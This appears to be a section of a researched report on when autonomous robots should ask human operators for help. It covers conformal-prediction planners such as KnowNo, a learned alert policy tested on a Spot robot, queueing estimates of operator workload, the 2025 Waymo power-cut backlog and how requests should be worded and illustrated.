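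Satyandra Gupta, whose students built RoboSAM, makes the economic argument for asking in Robohub's *SMEs need robots that know their limitations and ask for help* (2015). A robot that reaches for a part that has shifted can knock it further away, jam the machinery and shut down the whole line. Large car factories avoid this with custom equipment and long testing, which small and medium-sized firms (SMEs) making small batches can't afford. Gupta argues that calling for help before the attempt usually costs far less than a shutdown. In the decision rule, the loss from failure is large and the interruption is small.

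He contrasts this "human-on-call" arrangement with one in which a person watches the robot and takes over when it is about to make a mistake. A person on call can help several robots. Neither Robohub nor Copeland reports how accurate RoboSAM's estimates were or how often it called for help, so their accounts don't show how well the arrangement works.

A prediction made at the start can also go out of date. A factory bin changes little between the estimate and the grasp, but a scout robot may enter a tunnel that looks easy and meet debris 80 metres in. The scout would have to make a new estimate at each obstacle, with fewer similar cases to base it on than a robot that picks parts from the same bin all day.

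### Uncertainty in a language-model planner

Many newer robots plan with a large language model, which reads an instruction and a description of the surroundings and proposes what to do next. These models can be confidently wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system that decides when a robot with this kind of planner should ask for help. In one example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal.

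KnowNo has the language model write four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and adds E for an option that isn't listed. It then has the model choose one and records the probability the model assigns to each letter. These probabilities can't be assumed to be accurate, because a model may assign 0.9 to answers that are right only half the time.

KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that checks a model's scores against cases with known answers. The researchers collected 400 example situations, labelled the right option in each, and recorded the probability the model had given it. If a user wants the robot to succeed in 85 percent of situations, the basic method ranks the 400 probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 341st as its cut-off (0.85 × 401, rounded up). If that cut-off were 0.12, for example, the right option would have scored at least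 0.12 in 341 of the 400 examples. It should also do so in about 85 percent of new situations, if they are like the old ones.

In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.12. If exactly one is left, it goes ahead. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose. In the tunnel, the model might score driving over the debris at 0.55, going round it at 0.30 and anything else very low. Two options pass the cut-off, so the robot asks which to take. If driving over the debris scored 0.93, only that option would pass, and the robot would take it without asking.

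With a person's help, the robot is guaranteed to complete at least the chosen share of tasks. KnowNo uses a slightly stricter cut-off than the one above, so there is only a 1 percent chance that an unlucky set of examples will make the guarantee false. When a job has several steps, the researchers score each example by its worst step so that the guarantee covers the whole job.

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but the robot then has to ask more often. In tests on kitchen tasks with an 85 percent target, KnowNo asked for help in 67 percent of cases when it used Google's PaLM 2 and in 86 percent when it used OpenAI's GPT-3.5. It chose the right plan in 87 percent of cases with either model, compared with 62 percent for PaLM 2 without help.

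KnowNo asked for help in two cases out of three, which is a lot, although Ren and colleagues had made the tasks ambiguous on purpose. A simpler method, which adds up the model's uncorrected probabilities, had to ask in 81 percent of the kitchen cases to reach the same success rate. In another test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, with only partial information about them. It asked at least once in 92 percent of trials.

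KnowNo also ignores how much harm an interruption could do. The user picks a success rate, and the robot asks as often as it must to reach that rate, whether the operator is idle or under fire. Under the decision rule, the same robot should ask less on the hillside than in the tunnel. A commander could set a lower target success rate for the hillside, but would have to know in advance how much lower.

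### Unfamiliar and deceptive conditions

The guarantee depends on several assumptions that may not hold in combat. New situations must come from the same distribution as the examples, with each kind of case turning up about as often as it did there. The person must answer correctly, the written description must include the relevant objects, and the robot must be able to carry out the step it chooses. The last assumption did not always hold even in the kitchen, where the robot had the right plan in 87 percent of trials but completed the task in 76 percent.

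An enemy can deliberately violate the assumption that new situations resemble the old ones. Suppose the 400 examples come from a training range where netting across a path was always loose enough to drive through. The enemy then hangs netting that looks the same but is strong enough to wind round the tracks. The model gives 0.95 to driving on, no other option passes the cut-off, and the robot drives into the netting without asking. It could do this at every net it meets, and the 85 percent figure would falsely reassure the operator. Ren and colleagues did not test deception, but this failure follows from their assumptions.

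*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies the method to a related problem, in which a person's feedback marks the states where a robot goes wrong. The paper proves that when conditions change, the loss in the guarantee depends only on how far the pattern of the robot's errors has shifted. Starting farther from the obstacles, for example, may change the scene without changing the errors much, and the guarantee then stays nearly intact. This suggests that new scenery may do little harm, while an enemy who has learned which mistakes the robot makes could do a great deal. The paper also suggests monitoring how well each new observation fits the data already collected, which might reveal an unexpected snowfall but probably not netting that someone chose because it looks ordinary.

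The guarantee can still hold after a mild change. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) set their cut-off in a simulated grid of keys, balls and boxes, then tested the planner on 80 tasks in a smaller grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. With help, the planner reached 98 percent, above the target of 95 percent. But the tasks were the same four types as before, such as picking up one object and putting it next to another, and nobody had arranged the objects to mislead the robot.

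### Successors to KnowNo

Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce the number of requests. Ordinary training teaches language models to give right answers but doesn't discourage them from leaving a second option just above the cut-off. CoFineLLM adds a penalty for this during training, mainly when the right answer has also passed the cut-off, so that training improves accuracy before it narrows the options. At a 95 percent target, a small model asked for help at every step before training, at 12.7 percent of steps after ordinary training, and at 9.7 percent with the penalty.

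Requests also increase quickly as the target rises. The planner trained with the penalty asked at 1.0 percent of steps when the target was 85 percent, 4.4 percent when it was 90 percent, and 13.3 percent when it was 96 percent. If a commander insists on near-certain success, the robot will therefore interrupt operators much more often.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops KnowNo's assumption that the robot can do whatever it plans. The system generates ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and describes it in words. A model that handles both images and text then compares these descriptions with the instruction, and can answer that none of them fits. If only one outcome passes a conformal cut-off, the robot acts. If several options pass, it asks the person what they meant. If only "none" passes, it asks the person to guide the arm by hand, and later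 learns from the correction.

Of these two kinds of help, answering "the left one" takes a moment, while guiding an arm occupies the person's hands and eyes. In tests with a real arm that sorted cups, people guided the robot or answered it during 6 percent of time steps. The figure was 10 percent when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16 percent when the robot asked whenever several copies of its control software disagreed. For a task that required inserting a block into a hole, the figures were 5, 6 and 26 percent. The figures for the watching person leave out the time spent watching, so the real reduction in effort compared with that method was probably larger.

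Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, applied a related method to software that turns camera images and instructions directly into arm movements. A small added network estimates how far each movement is from what an expert would do, and the robot asks for help when the estimate is above a set limit. To choose the limit, they tried many values on complete practice tasks and counted the failures. They kept only the values that passed a statistical test against the permitted failure rate, then chose the one with the fewest requests. They based the limit on whether the whole task succeeds because an odd-looking movement is often harmless.

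In simulation, one version raised average success from 62.8 to 72.0 percent. The same number of requests at random moments raised it only to 65.5 percent, so most of the benefit came from asking at the right time. But the robot asked for help at 49 percent of its decision points, and the expert was another program that always answered. A human operator could hardly answer requests that often for one arm, let alone for ten vehicles.

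Pathak and Krishna tested a simpler method, letting the model say how sure it is, on six open models that take both images and text, and found that it did not work. When asked why an object had slipped, one model rated its confidence at 50 out of 100 every time and another at 100 every time. Some chose "cannot be determined" for nearly every failure when that option was listed last, but diagnosed nearly all of them when it was listed first. None adjusted its requests properly when the stated penalty for asking a question changed from 1 to 10. These were fairly small models, tested on about 35 failures of each type, and the leading models of 2026 may do better. Until someone has tested this on a particular robot, its designers should base the decision to ask on how often the robot has been right.

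### Learning from past requests

Most of these methods estimate how well the robot would do alone and assume that a person's help will be good. But an operator who gives bad directions or can't see the problem doesn't improve the robot's chance of success. Jiang and colleagues find the same gap in earlier work, citing systems that ask when expected performance drops, when the software is uncertain, or when the robot may be about to enter a state it can't get out of. The last of these, by Xie and colleagues, matches the advice for a robot that might tip over.

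The CSIRO team therefore used past requests to teach a robot when help was likely to be useful. The robot explores an unknown area alone, and the operator can help by placing a waypoint, a mark on the map that the robot drives to before it resumes exploring. At each moment, the software chooses whether to continue or ask for help, based on maps of how hard the nearby ground is to cross and on the robot's recent speed, its changes of position, the area it has explored and the time since its last alert. This history helps the software distinguish a robot that is running out of options from one that has paused and is recovering.

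A neural network uses this information to predict two values between 0 and 1. The first, autonomous progress, is how well the robot will explore if left alone. The researchers took the training values for it from stretches of earlier runs when the robot was not following a person's waypoint. The second, the helpfulness of the human, is how much exploration will follow if the operator steps in. They measured this by how much the explored area grew after past interventions.

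These predictions roughly correspond to the decision rule's chances of success alone and with help. Another part of the network estimates the long-run value of continuing and of asking, and the robot takes the option with the higher value, so the network does not subtract one prediction from the other. Learning to make the two predictions improves the information used for those estimates.

The software learned from recorded runs which choices led to high rewards, a method called offline reinforcement learning, so the robot did not have to practise on live operators. The software earned 1 point for each time step in which the explored area grew and lost 1 otherwise. A request that led to useful help earned 6 to 11 points, depending on how much ground the robot then covered, while one that led to help that achieved nothing lost 1. If nobody responded to a request, the software gained 1 point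 if the robot stayed stuck, since the request had been justified, and lost 1 if the robot got moving by itself.

This scoring leaves out most of the costs in the decision rule. The robot loses one point for a useless request whether the operator is idle or busy with something important, and its inputs do not indicate which. So although it has learned a good deal about when help works, it has learned very little about when asking would bother the operator.

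The training data came from 134 runs in simulated tunnels with narrow passages, junctions, dead ends and uneven ground. These runs produced over 99,000 sequences of 100 time steps each. Because the quality of human help depends on expertise, the researchers varied it by adding simulated operators modelled on 27 people from an earlier study, both novices and experts.

They then tested the robot in simulation on new maps. With simulated experts helping, it explored 232 square metres on average, compared with 199 using the fixed thresholds. With simulated novices, it explored 217, compared with 190. A much simpler policy, which asked for help whenever predicted progress was below 0.2 and predicted helpfulness was above 0.2, averaged 219 with experts and 205 with novices. Applying a simple rule to the two predictions therefore achieved more than half of the full policy's improvement over the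 fixed thresholds, and operators would find the rule easier to understand.

A robot that makes progress after getting help might have recovered without it. To check this, the researchers replayed 40 situations in simulation, each once with help and once without. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help, so the interventions did some good on average.

### The trial with a Spot robot

Twenty people then supervised a real robot outdoors, a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot. Each person did three ten-minute sessions in random order, one with no alerts, one with threshold alerts and one with learned alerts. They followed the robot on a map and could place waypoints when they thought it needed help. Throughout, they also had to accept or reject the robot's labels for photographs of objects it had detected, so they could not just watch the robot. An alert counted as successful if the person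 stepped in and the explored area then grew before the next alert or the end of the session.

| Average per session | No alerts | Threshold alerts | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that succeeded | none | 47% | 63% |
| Recovery time after an alert (seconds) | none | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
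| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

With learned alerts, the robot explored 14 percent more ground than with threshold alerts and 19 percent more than with no alerts. People also reported less workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire with learned alerts than in either other condition. All these differences were statistically significant. Jiang and colleagues found no significant difference in trust or recovery time. People rated the two kinds of alert about equally useful, although one kind interrupted them much more often.

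Threshold alerts added only 27 square metres to what people achieved without alerts, a small gain when individual results typically varied by more than 100. However, alerts lowered workload by about 8 points. Participants said the alerts saved them from constantly checking the robot, particularly while they were busy with the photographs. This supports the idea that operators who expect a robot to alert them need to check it less often, at least when they are calm and have only one robot.

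Multiplying the averages gives about eight successful alerts per session with thresholds and seven with the learned policy, so the extra ground did not come from more successful alerts. The number of unsuccessful alerts differed more, at about nine with thresholds and four with the learned policy. Better timing may explain the extra ground, or people may have made better decisions because fewer pointless alerts distracted them.

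The definition of success also favours a policy that asks less. Seventeen alerts in ten minutes come about 35 seconds apart, while 10.7 come about 56 seconds apart, which gives the robot more time to make progress that counts as a success. This may explain some of the gap between 47 and 63 percent, but the area explored and the workload scores do not depend on the definition.

The policy worked on a real robot outdoors although it had learned in simulated tunnels, which is encouraging for anyone who can't collect training data where a robot will work. But the trial covered one robot, one kind of task and twenty people, most of them novices. The participants were in no danger, and a neglected photograph had no serious consequences. Soldiers under fire may answer late or badly, and a robot that learned from calm operators would then overestimate how much the soldiers' answers would help.

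A military version would also need a different measure of success. A robot that hides behind a wall while a patrol passes is doing its job, but the CSIRO scoring would deduct a point at every time step for not exploring. Its designers would have to reward it for achieving the commander's goal, then collect records of requests made while pursuing that goal. Exercises could provide some of these records, though soldiers may act differently when they know nobody is trying to kill them.

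The policy would also have to learn how disruptive a request is when the operator has several robots. In the trial, an unnecessary alert interrupted someone who was sorting photographs, but an operator with ten vehicles might have to stop in the middle of helping another robot.

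## How requests add to the operator's workload

Each request takes some of the operator's time, and any other robot that needs help during that time has to wait. The trial with the Spot robot could not show this waiting because each person had only one robot. The wait depends on how often the robots need help, how long it takes to help each one, and whether their requests overlap.

### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

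Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, explain a simple way to estimate how many robots one person can manage. It needs two measurements. Neglect time is how long, on average, the operator can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long, on average, the operator must then spend on the robot to get it working at its best again. The number of robots that one person can manage, the fan-out, is:

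fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If a robot works well alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, its fan-out is 10. While it works, the operator can spend a minute on each of nine other robots and return just as the first one needs help again. The "plus one" in the formula represents the first robot.

This is an upper limit, and it applies only to identical robots that work independently. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to attend to the rest. Suppose nine of the ten robots can work alone for 9 minutes but the tenth for only 5. The other nine need 9 minutes of attention in total, so the tenth will need help before the operator gets back to it.

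Neglect time also depends on the environment and on how well the robot must perform. A robot in a cluttered place with many branching paths goes wrong sooner than one in an open field, so a neglect time measured on a training range may be far too high for a tunnel. A commander who will accept slower exploration can leave the robot alone for longer. Researchers can measure both times with a single robot by giving its operator a second task and recording how the robot's performance falls and recovers. This is cheaper than testing whole teams, but it misses delays that occur only with several robots.

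*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) lists several delays that can occur when one operator supervises multiple robots. A robot may have to wait while the operator helps another one. It may perform badly for a while because the operator has lost track of it. The operator also takes time to decide which robot to deal with next and to regain situation awareness after switching to it, and the robot's performance can keep falling meanwhile.

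Requests mainly shorten the delay that occurs when an operator loses track of a robot, provided the robot detects that it is in trouble. They don't shorten the queue for the operator's attention, and robots that ask unnecessarily make it longer.

### Ten robots in a queue

A standard queueing calculation, which also applies to a mechanic who looks after several machines, shows how much the waiting matters. Suppose ten robots each work for an average of 9 minutes before they need help, and the operator takes an average of 1 minute to help one. Both times vary at random, and the robots get stuck independently of each other. The operator answers requests in the order they arrive.

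Let k be the number of robots that are stuck, including the one the operator is helping. The other 10 − k robots each get stuck at an average rate of one-ninth per minute, and the operator frees robots at a rate of one per minute. Over a long period, the number of stuck robots must rise from k to k + 1 as often as it falls from k + 1 to k. If P(k) is the share of the time that exactly k robots are stuck, then:

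P(k + 1) = P(k) × (10 − k) ÷ 9

If the case with no stuck robots has a weight of 1, the weights for one to five stuck robots are 1.111, 1.111, 0.988, 0.768 and 0.512. They keep falling, to 0.001 when all ten are stuck. All eleven weights add up to 5.954. The share of time with no robots stuck is therefore 1 ÷ 5.954, or 16.8 percent, and the operator is busy for the other 83.2 percent.

An operator who is busy 83.2 percent of the time helps 0.832 robots a minute, so each of the ten robots gets help once every 10 ÷ 0.832 = 12.0 minutes. The robot spends 9 of those minutes working and 1 being helped, which leaves 2.0 minutes of waiting. By the same method, an operator with five robots is busy 47.5 percent of the time, and the average wait is 0.52 minutes, or about 31 seconds.

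| Team | Operator busy | Average wait (minutes) | Robots working, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 robots | 48% | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| 10 robots | 83% | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| 15 robots | 98% | 5.3 | 8.8 |
| 10 robots, 1.5 minutes to help each | 96% | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| 10 robots, asking half as often | 51% | 0.7 | 9.1 |

With random timing, an average of only 7.5 of the ten robots are working at any moment, whereas the fan-out formula implies that nine will be working while the operator helps the tenth. Five more robots would raise the average by only 1.3, because the extra ones would spend most of their time in the queue.

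In the fourth row, the operator needs an extra half minute per request to regain situation awareness. The average wait rises from 2.0 to 5.2 minutes, because each robot's extra half minute also delays every robot waiting behind it. Halving the number of requests helps more than halving the team would, because nearly all ten robots keep working.

An operator who spends 83 percent of the time on requests has only about ten minutes in each hour, scattered between requests, for everything else. A soldier who also has to study photographs or watch for the enemy could not keep up that workload.

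### Experiments with up to eight robots

In an experiment reported in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011), 16 people managed teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. Each team had eight minutes to collect up to 22 objects from a maze. A message appeared beside a robot's button when the robot had no destination, needed help picking up an object, or might not get out in time. These messages worked much like requests for help. To help a robot pick up an object, the person had to find a named city on a map, a task that stood in for examining a camera image. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still in the maze at the end.

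The number of objects peaked with about six robots, while the number of lost robots rose each time the team grew. Scores were therefore best with four to six robots. A separate experiment with 12 people showed the same trend.

In the queue calculation, each extra robot adds less than the one before but never reduces the number working. In the maze, extra robots made the results worse. People with eight robots could have left two outside, but only three of the 16 did anything like this. The rest tended to send in too many, then spent the last minute rushing out robots that were carrying nothing. Operators may therefore not notice when they have more robots than they can manage, and a commander should probably set the limit for them. The best number will vary, since six suited a game in which finding a city took about 20 seconds.

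### Requests that arrive together

In the queue calculation, all ten robots are stuck at once only about 0.02 percent of the time, because each gets stuck independently. Real robots often get stuck for a common reason. A column of vehicles may reach the same flooded ditch. Ten robots with the same software will probably all hesitate at the same kind of netting. An enemy who spreads smoke across a valley can confuse every camera in it.

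If ten robots ask for help at once and each needs a minute of the operator's time, the last one waits 9 minutes and the average wait is 4.5 minutes. An operator who usually keeps up can therefore fall far behind within seconds.

In a tightly coordinated team, such as robots that must keep formation, one stuck robot can halt all the others. Elmaliah and Kaminka have studied such teams. Suppose each of ten robots gets stuck once in every 9 minutes of movement, as before, but all ten must stop whenever one does. The team then moves for an average of 54 seconds between stops. If freeing a robot takes a minute, the team moves less than half the time, even though the operator never has more than one robot to help. A request from one of these robots should therefore rank higher than one from a robot working alone.

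### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the power cut caused "a concentrated spike" in confirmation requests. This created a backlog, and some answers came late enough to add to the congestion.

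Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic signals had failed by noon, but for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 pm, requests began to rise far above their usual number. The cars are designed to wait for an answer, so some stood still at dark junctions. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and worked faster to park the cars or bring them back.

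Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. The company logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes there, in the category regulators use for cars that can't proceed without outside assistance. In over 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic, so it doesn't show how many cars were waiting for a late answer.

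The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) describes "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, but it probably counted stops rather than cars, since only 829 robotaxis were in the area. It also reports that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo said that the surge of requests had also slowed its answers to the hotline for emergency crews, so crews who needed a car moved had trouble reaching someone who could do it.

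Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. But the rule that made the cars ask for confirmation and wait was also part of the problem. Waymo had introduced it as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars. Each car asks without taking the other cars' requests into account, so a rule that causes little delay when one light fails can block traffic across a city when hundreds fail.

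Waymo has since added an alarm that goes off when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase. Its staff can also mark a region as having a power cut, which gives cars there more information so that they ask less often. One message can then replace hundreds of separate answers. An army could similarly let an operator tell every robot that the netting on a certain road is safe to drive through. A wrong answer would send every robot into the netting, so the operator should probably wait until one robot has got through before telling the others.

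Waymo could stop carrying passengers and bring its cars home, an option that an army may not have. Its staff were also far from danger, and nobody was trying to overload them, as an enemy might with decoys.

### Call centres and extra operators

Kane, Velagapudi and Scerri proposed handling robots' requests like calls to a call centre, where any free operator can take the next one. Waymo's remote assistance works in much the same way. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that its staff answer specific requests rather than monitoring the cars continuously, and that the car can use or reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars each.

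That ratio can work only if the average car needs less than about 1.4 minutes of a person's time per hour. It is not publicly known whether Waymo is close to this limit. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies, including Waymo, answered a senator's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often people intervened. Missy Cummings, who worked on the maze experiments, argued after the power cut that regulators need to control how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

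Sharing robots between operators shortens the queue even if nobody works faster. Suppose two operators have the ten robots from the earlier example. If each takes five, a request waits 31 seconds on average. If both take requests from all ten, the average wait falls to about 12 seconds, because a robot no longer waits for a busy operator while the other is free.

However, an operator who shares ten robots with a colleague will know less about each of them. If knowing less adds more than about 12 seconds to each answer, the robots will be out of action for longer than if each operator had kept five. A call centre therefore suits questions that anyone can answer from a picture, such as whether a traffic light is dark. It suits the tunnel robot less well, because that robot's own operator may know that another squad has already walked past the debris.

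A second operator reduces the wait far more than most other changes, but these robots are meant to let a few soldiers control many machines. Moving robots from one operator to another during a mission can also cause trouble. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people watched seven-second clips of simulated drones, said which colour of drone had disappeared, and rated their workload. When the number of drones fell slightly from one clip to the next, workload tended to stay higher than for people who had been watching the smaller number all along. When the number rose by eight, accuracy fell, and people described large increases as stressful.

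If an enemy disables one operator and five robots pass to a colleague, the colleague will face a jump of this kind. It might be better to hand the robots over one at a time, starting with those that can't safely wait. This inference is tentative because the people in the study only watched drones and had no requests to answer.

### Choosing which robot to help first

Answering requests in order of arrival is simple, but it can keep robots waiting much longer than necessary. Suppose ten requests arrive together. Five need a yes or no that takes 10 seconds, and the other five take 110 seconds each. In random order, the average wait is 4.5 minutes. If the operator answers the short ones first, the average falls to about 2.4 minutes. The order should also depend on danger, because a robot on an exposed hillside may be destroyed before its turn.

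Fong's QueryManager ranked questions by urgency, and Waymo told the San Francisco hearing that it had created a form of triage for operational problems. Ranking is harder when vehicles block each other. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis blocked others during the power cut, so staff might have to free particular cars first. Software that treats each request separately would not account for this, though an operator looking at a map might see it at once.

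Crandall and colleagues tested whether software could order priorities better than people. They used records from the first maze experiment to simulate missions, then searched for the best order of priorities in each of the eight minutes. Their model predicted that operators with eight robots would score nearly three points more if they followed those priorities.

Twelve new people then managed eight robots in three ways. In the manual version, they chose each robot themselves. In the guided version, the screen highlighted the robots the model recommended, but people could pick another. In the automatic version, they pressed a "Next" button and the software chose the robot, though they could switch off a choice they disliked.

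The automatic version did not produce the predicted gain. It had the lowest average score, although the three versions did not differ significantly (p = 0.609). People took about 1.6 seconds longer to help each robot in the automatic version than in the manual one, probably because they had not chosen the robot themselves and first had to work out its situation. A computer upgrade had also made the predictions less accurate, because it made the mouse wheel more sensitive and cut the time needed to find a city from 20 to 15 seconds.

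People reported less workload when the software chose for them, but eight of the twelve liked that version least. Eight liked the guided version best, and several said its highlights drew their attention to a robot they might have missed. Crandall and colleagues concluded that models "should guide rather than dictate" where operators direct their attention.

The evidence for guidance is weaker than that conclusion may suggest, because guidance did not significantly raise scores either. The experiment had only twelve participants, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, guidance seems safer for combat because an operator can ignore a bad recommendation. Software that controls the order of requests may make the operator answer a routine question about debris while another robot is carrying a casualty that the software has no data on.

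### One commander and about 100 robots

A field study seems to contradict the small numbers from the maze. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) firmly conclude that one person can. They studied a team in OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme on swarms for urban missions. In November 2021, the team sent drones and small ground vehicles into a mock town at Fort Campbell to gather information, find targets and deal with simulated enemies. One commander at a time controlled the swarm through a virtual reality headset, from a room with no view of the vehicles.

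The commander could manage so many vehicles because a single instruction could send dozens of drones. On 16 November, the plan for 91 real vehicles contained eight instructions, called tactics, such as surveying a building. Software could choose suitable vehicles for each tactic, and the vehicles planned their own routes. Fan-out assumes that the operator helps one independent robot at a time, so it doesn't apply well to a commander who directs robots in groups.

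The vehicles also dealt with many of their problems without the commander. When two got in each other's way, they first tried to sort it out themselves. When a drone's battery was low, another could automatically take over, and ground vehicles that the simulated enemy had disabled drove themselves to a "medic" for revival. If ten robots can solve half of their problems alone or with each other's help, the average wait falls from 2 minutes to about 45 seconds, as the last row of the queue table shows.

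To measure overload, Adams and colleagues fitted the commanders with sensors for heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and recorded the noise in the room. An algorithm turned these measurements into a workload estimate every five seconds, on a scale of roughly 0 to 100. An estimate of 60 or more counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates over twelve shifts, 377 (3.1 percent) reached that level.

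Some periods were much busier than that average. On 16 November, visiting officials were watching, and the team wanted as many vehicles as possible moving for the first 35 minutes. During that time, 16.2 percent of the estimates showed overload. The commander usually waited for blocked vehicles to free themselves, but this time issued new instructions to clear them. The highest estimate of the day came a few minutes later, when the commander was trying to find out which vehicles were still blocked and whether those flying back had finished their work or been disabled. The longest continuous overload, 3 minutes and 35 seconds, also came while the commander was working out which vehicles were still active and which drones needed new batteries.

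The figures are rough. An eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so the visual workload estimates came from a model of a different task. The noise meter kept failing, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values based on its good readings. Stress also seems to have raised some estimates, since the algorithm sometimes indicated heavy physical effort when a commander was not moving much.

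The only two commanders had both helped to develop the system and used it for several hours a week. On the main days of data collection, the swarm included 81 to 93 real vehicles, and simulated ones brought the total above 100. The simulated vehicles always carried out their instructions, which real ones sometimes failed to do. One person commanded the swarm but needed other team members to change batteries and watch for safety problems.

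The study therefore shows that a trained person can direct about 100 vehicles if most of them can operate without help and the mission can succeed without those that fail. It doesn't show that one person could free 100 stuck robots, because the 3.1 percent measures the commander's workload and not how long blocked vehicles waited for help. An army that wants every ground vehicle to arrive should plan for teams closer in size to those in the maze until it has tested larger ones.

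The commander spent some of their busiest minutes finding out what had happened to vehicles that had stopped or turned back. A short message from each group with the numbers of vehicles that were disabled and that had finished might have saved much of that effort, while ninety separate messages would have added to it.

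## What a request should say and how it should reach the operator

A request that is hard to understand delays other robots as well as the one that sent it. In the queue of ten robots, an extra half minute per request more than doubled the average wait. A message such as "Robot 3 needs assistance" can easily add that half minute, because the operator has to find Robot 3 on the map, open its camera, work out why it has stopped, and guess what it needs and how soon.

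### Rewriting a bad request

If Robot 3 is the scout in the tunnel, it could send a photograph with this message: "Robot 3, tunnel, 80 m in. Stopped at debris that may be loose. Go over it (A), along left wall (B), or back out (C)? Gets over 6 in 10 such heaps. If no answer by 14:35, will back out to last junction." The operator can read this in about fifteen seconds and answer with one letter.

A request that gives the robot's name, position and problem saves the operator from having to find them out. In *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (Tellex, Knepper and colleagues, 2014), a team of robots assembling furniture asked people for help. The robots said only "Please help me" to some participants. One of these participants complained that the robots could not communicate their actual problem, and that it was unclear which robot had it.

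The message also explains why the robot stopped and how likely it is to succeed. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes three levels of information a robot can show: what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen, including how uncertain it is. The study tested displays based on these levels with 45 college students who monitored a simulated ground vehicle. Showing more than the vehicle's status did not significantly improve students' answers to questions about the situation or significantly change their workload.

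The case for including a confidence figure therefore rests mostly on reasoning. The figure is useful when it could change the operator's answer. For example, an operator might choose the wall if the robot crosses 6 in 10 similar heaps, but the heap if it crosses 19 in 20. A robot with no reliable record of similar heaps should leave the figure out, because the operator may trust a meaningless number.

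According to *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC) Human Machine Communication* (Fout and Ploski, 2018), a thesis on teams of Marines and machines, an interface should let people observe what a machine is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it. The lettered options make the robot easy to direct, and the deadline and fallback make it predictable. An operator who knows that the robot will back out to a junction at 14:35 may decide that this is good enough and carry on with the photographs.

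### The Army's test of pictures and text

An Army Research Laboratory experiment shows how much the pictures sent with a request can matter. In *Soldier–Robot Team Communication*, Barber, Abich and colleagues (2018) tested 29 soldiers from the officer candidate school at Fort Benning, Georgia. Each soldier moved along a fixed route through a simulated Middle Eastern town and clicked on enemies among friendly soldiers and civilians. Meanwhile, a robot on a different route sent 32 requests in about ten minutes, asking which way to go to avoid obstacles or which building to watch. Each request came with an aerial view and a view from the robot's camera.

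The researchers compared two ways of drawing each kind of request. For routes, one design used long arrows that showed where each route led and what obstacles lay along it, while the other used short, bold arrows that showed only the direction. For buildings, one design put boxes around the candidates, while the other also greyed out the surroundings in the camera view and added detail to the aerial view.

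| Design | Correct answers | Response time (seconds) | Workload (NASA-TLX) | Usability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes, long arrows | 72% | 5.10 | 16.4 | 77.7 |
| Routes, short arrows | 55% | 4.23 | 13.3 | 79.8 |
| Buildings, boxes only | 57% | 4.45 | 14.4 | 78.3 |
| Buildings, boxes and greyed-out surroundings | 45% | 3.80 | 12.9 | 81.4 |

Both differences in accuracy were statistically significant, but neither difference in response time was. The long arrows caused significantly more workload than the short ones, probably because they gave soldiers more to look at. The extra workload seems worth it for 17 more correct answers in every hundred. In the tunnel, the photograph should therefore show each route all the way past the debris, so that the operator can see where the route comes out.

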